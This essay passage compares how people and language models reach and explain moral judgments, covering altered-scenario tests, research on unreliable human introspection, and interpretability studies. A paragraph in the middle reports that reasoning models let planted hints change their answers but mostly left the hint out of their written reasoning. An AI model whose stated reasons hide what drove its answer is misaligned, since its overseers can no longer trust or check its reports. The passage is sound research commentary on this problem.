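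The high correlations on the original scenarios were weaker evidence than they looked, because people rated all 30 scenarios as clearly good or clearly bad, with no average between −1.9 and 2.4. A rater that gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would have correlated with people at 0.99, so the models could have matched people this closely without weighing anything as people do. After the changes, the average human rating switched between good and bad in eight scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

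Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize by similar wording rather than similar meaning. That fits GPT-4o-mini's rating for running a marathon but is too strong as a summary of all the results. GPT-4o-mini's rating changed by more than two points when rats replaced the cats, and Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more often. People didn't always read carefully either. They gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", which suggests that some of them misread "into" as "across".

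All four models are also small or old by 2026 standards, so a current leading model might rate the altered scenarios differently. Still, the results show that ratings can have a correlation of 0.99 on familiar cases and differ greatly on cases that look almost the same.

### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people cannot reliably report why they reached a verdict. Researchers therefore may not be able to use these reports to compare people's reasons with what they find inside a model. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they mentioned things like the quality of the knit. None mentioned the position, and almost all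 denied that it could have affected them.

Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations of their own behaviour tended to match the guesses of observers who had only read about the situation. If participants had identified the real causes by introspection, their explanations should have been more accurate than the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. An explanation of this kind is right only when the usual cause happens to be the real one.

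People also have trouble explaining their moral judgments. In the trolley study by Hauser and colleagues, most people who judged the two standard cases differently couldn't give a principle that distinguished them. We would expect this if the rules are unconscious, as Mikhail believes.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues described a more extreme version they called moral dumbfounding. They told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Most people said this was wrong and cited dangers such as birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out these dangers, many withdrew their reasons but still said it was wrong. Haidt took this as evidence that people had an intuition first and looked for reasons afterwards.

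Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) challenged this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. They found that many participants didn't believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow. If someone thinks such a relationship is likely to do damage, harm may be her real reason, and she may have withdrawn it only because the interviewer wouldn't accept it. Once the researchers took such beliefs into account, hardly anyone was left without a reason.

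So people's reasons are some evidence, but researchers have to check them. Psychologists have generally put more trust in reports of what someone is attending to at the time, such as thinking aloud while adding 27 and 35, than in later explanations of what caused a choice, which the shoppers had to give.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku explained a sum

Researchers can check a model's explanation against its internal states. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two main paths running in parallel. One estimated that the answer was somewhere near 92. The other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together the two results gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

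When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. It presumably learned this explanation from text in which people describe adding that way. It learned the parallel paths separately, because they helped it predict the right answer. The explanation would be accurate for many of those people, but not for the model.

This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found. A shopper who mentions the knit gives a common reason for choosing stockings, and the model's explanation described a common way of doing sums. Both people and models can give an explanation that sounds right without basing it on what actually happened, though this doesn't show that they produce their explanations by the same process.

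Later studies tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favours a certain option. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably caused the change. When this happened, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A model might similarly condemn an act because of one feature but cite a different feature in its explanation.

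Models can sometimes report more than they could have learned from human explanations. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays using randomly chosen weights for each attribute. They never told the model the weights, but it could afterwards describe them with some accuracy. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have inferred them from what people usually prefer. Lindsey (2025) inserted the activation pattern for a concept into models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, named the concept correctly about 20% of the time.

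Given these results, researchers can use a model's stated reasons as hypotheses about its process. If a model says a lie was wrong because it broke someone's trust, they can change only that detail, so that the lie breaks nobody's trust. If the verdict stays the same, trust probably didn't decide it, though another feature may have been enough to produce the same verdict without it. Researchers can test people's reasons the same way, as long as different people see the two versions.

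### Predicting verdicts in new cases

Suppose one system condemns every act that breaks a promise and another condemns every act that harms someone. In a test where every broken promise hurts someone and no other act does, they agree on every item. In a new set of cases, one in five involves a broken promise that hurts nobody or a kept promise that does harm. The systems disagree on all of these, so their agreement falls to 80%. A thousand more items of the original kind wouldn't have revealed this difference.

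Agreement between a person and a model on tested cases therefore supports predictions about new cases only to the extent that both respond to the same features. Researchers can measure this by changing one feature at a time and comparing how much the person's and the model's judgments change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this with 22 models and 132 people in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started with dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family.

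All three changes made both people and models more willing to break the rule on average. People's willingness rose most when family was involved (12 percentage points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8 points). Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift as they did in the altered versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the originals, but its shifts in the family versions hardly correlated with theirs (0.09). OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35%, but its shifts in the versions about suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. The comparison with people used only 20 dilemmas, so correlations below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and most of the correlations Sauter and Schirmer list are below that. The study is therefore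 better evidence that agreement doesn't guarantee similar shifts than evidence for a ranking of models.

It also limits what researchers can conclude from the altered scenarios. GPT-4o-mini hardly reacted to those, but its shifts here correlated with people's at between 0.28 and 0.50. A model can miss a changed word in one setting and respond to a changed circumstance in another, so researchers have to test sensitivity to a feature in cases like the ones they want to predict.

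Most tests also make the relevant features easy to find. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had 590 people compare moral analyses by six models with analyses by people without philosophical training. On short published scenarios, which contained little besides the morally relevant facts, every model did at least as well as people. They then wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. On these, several of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. A model that weighs promises and harms as a person does can still reach a different verdict if it overlooks a promise.
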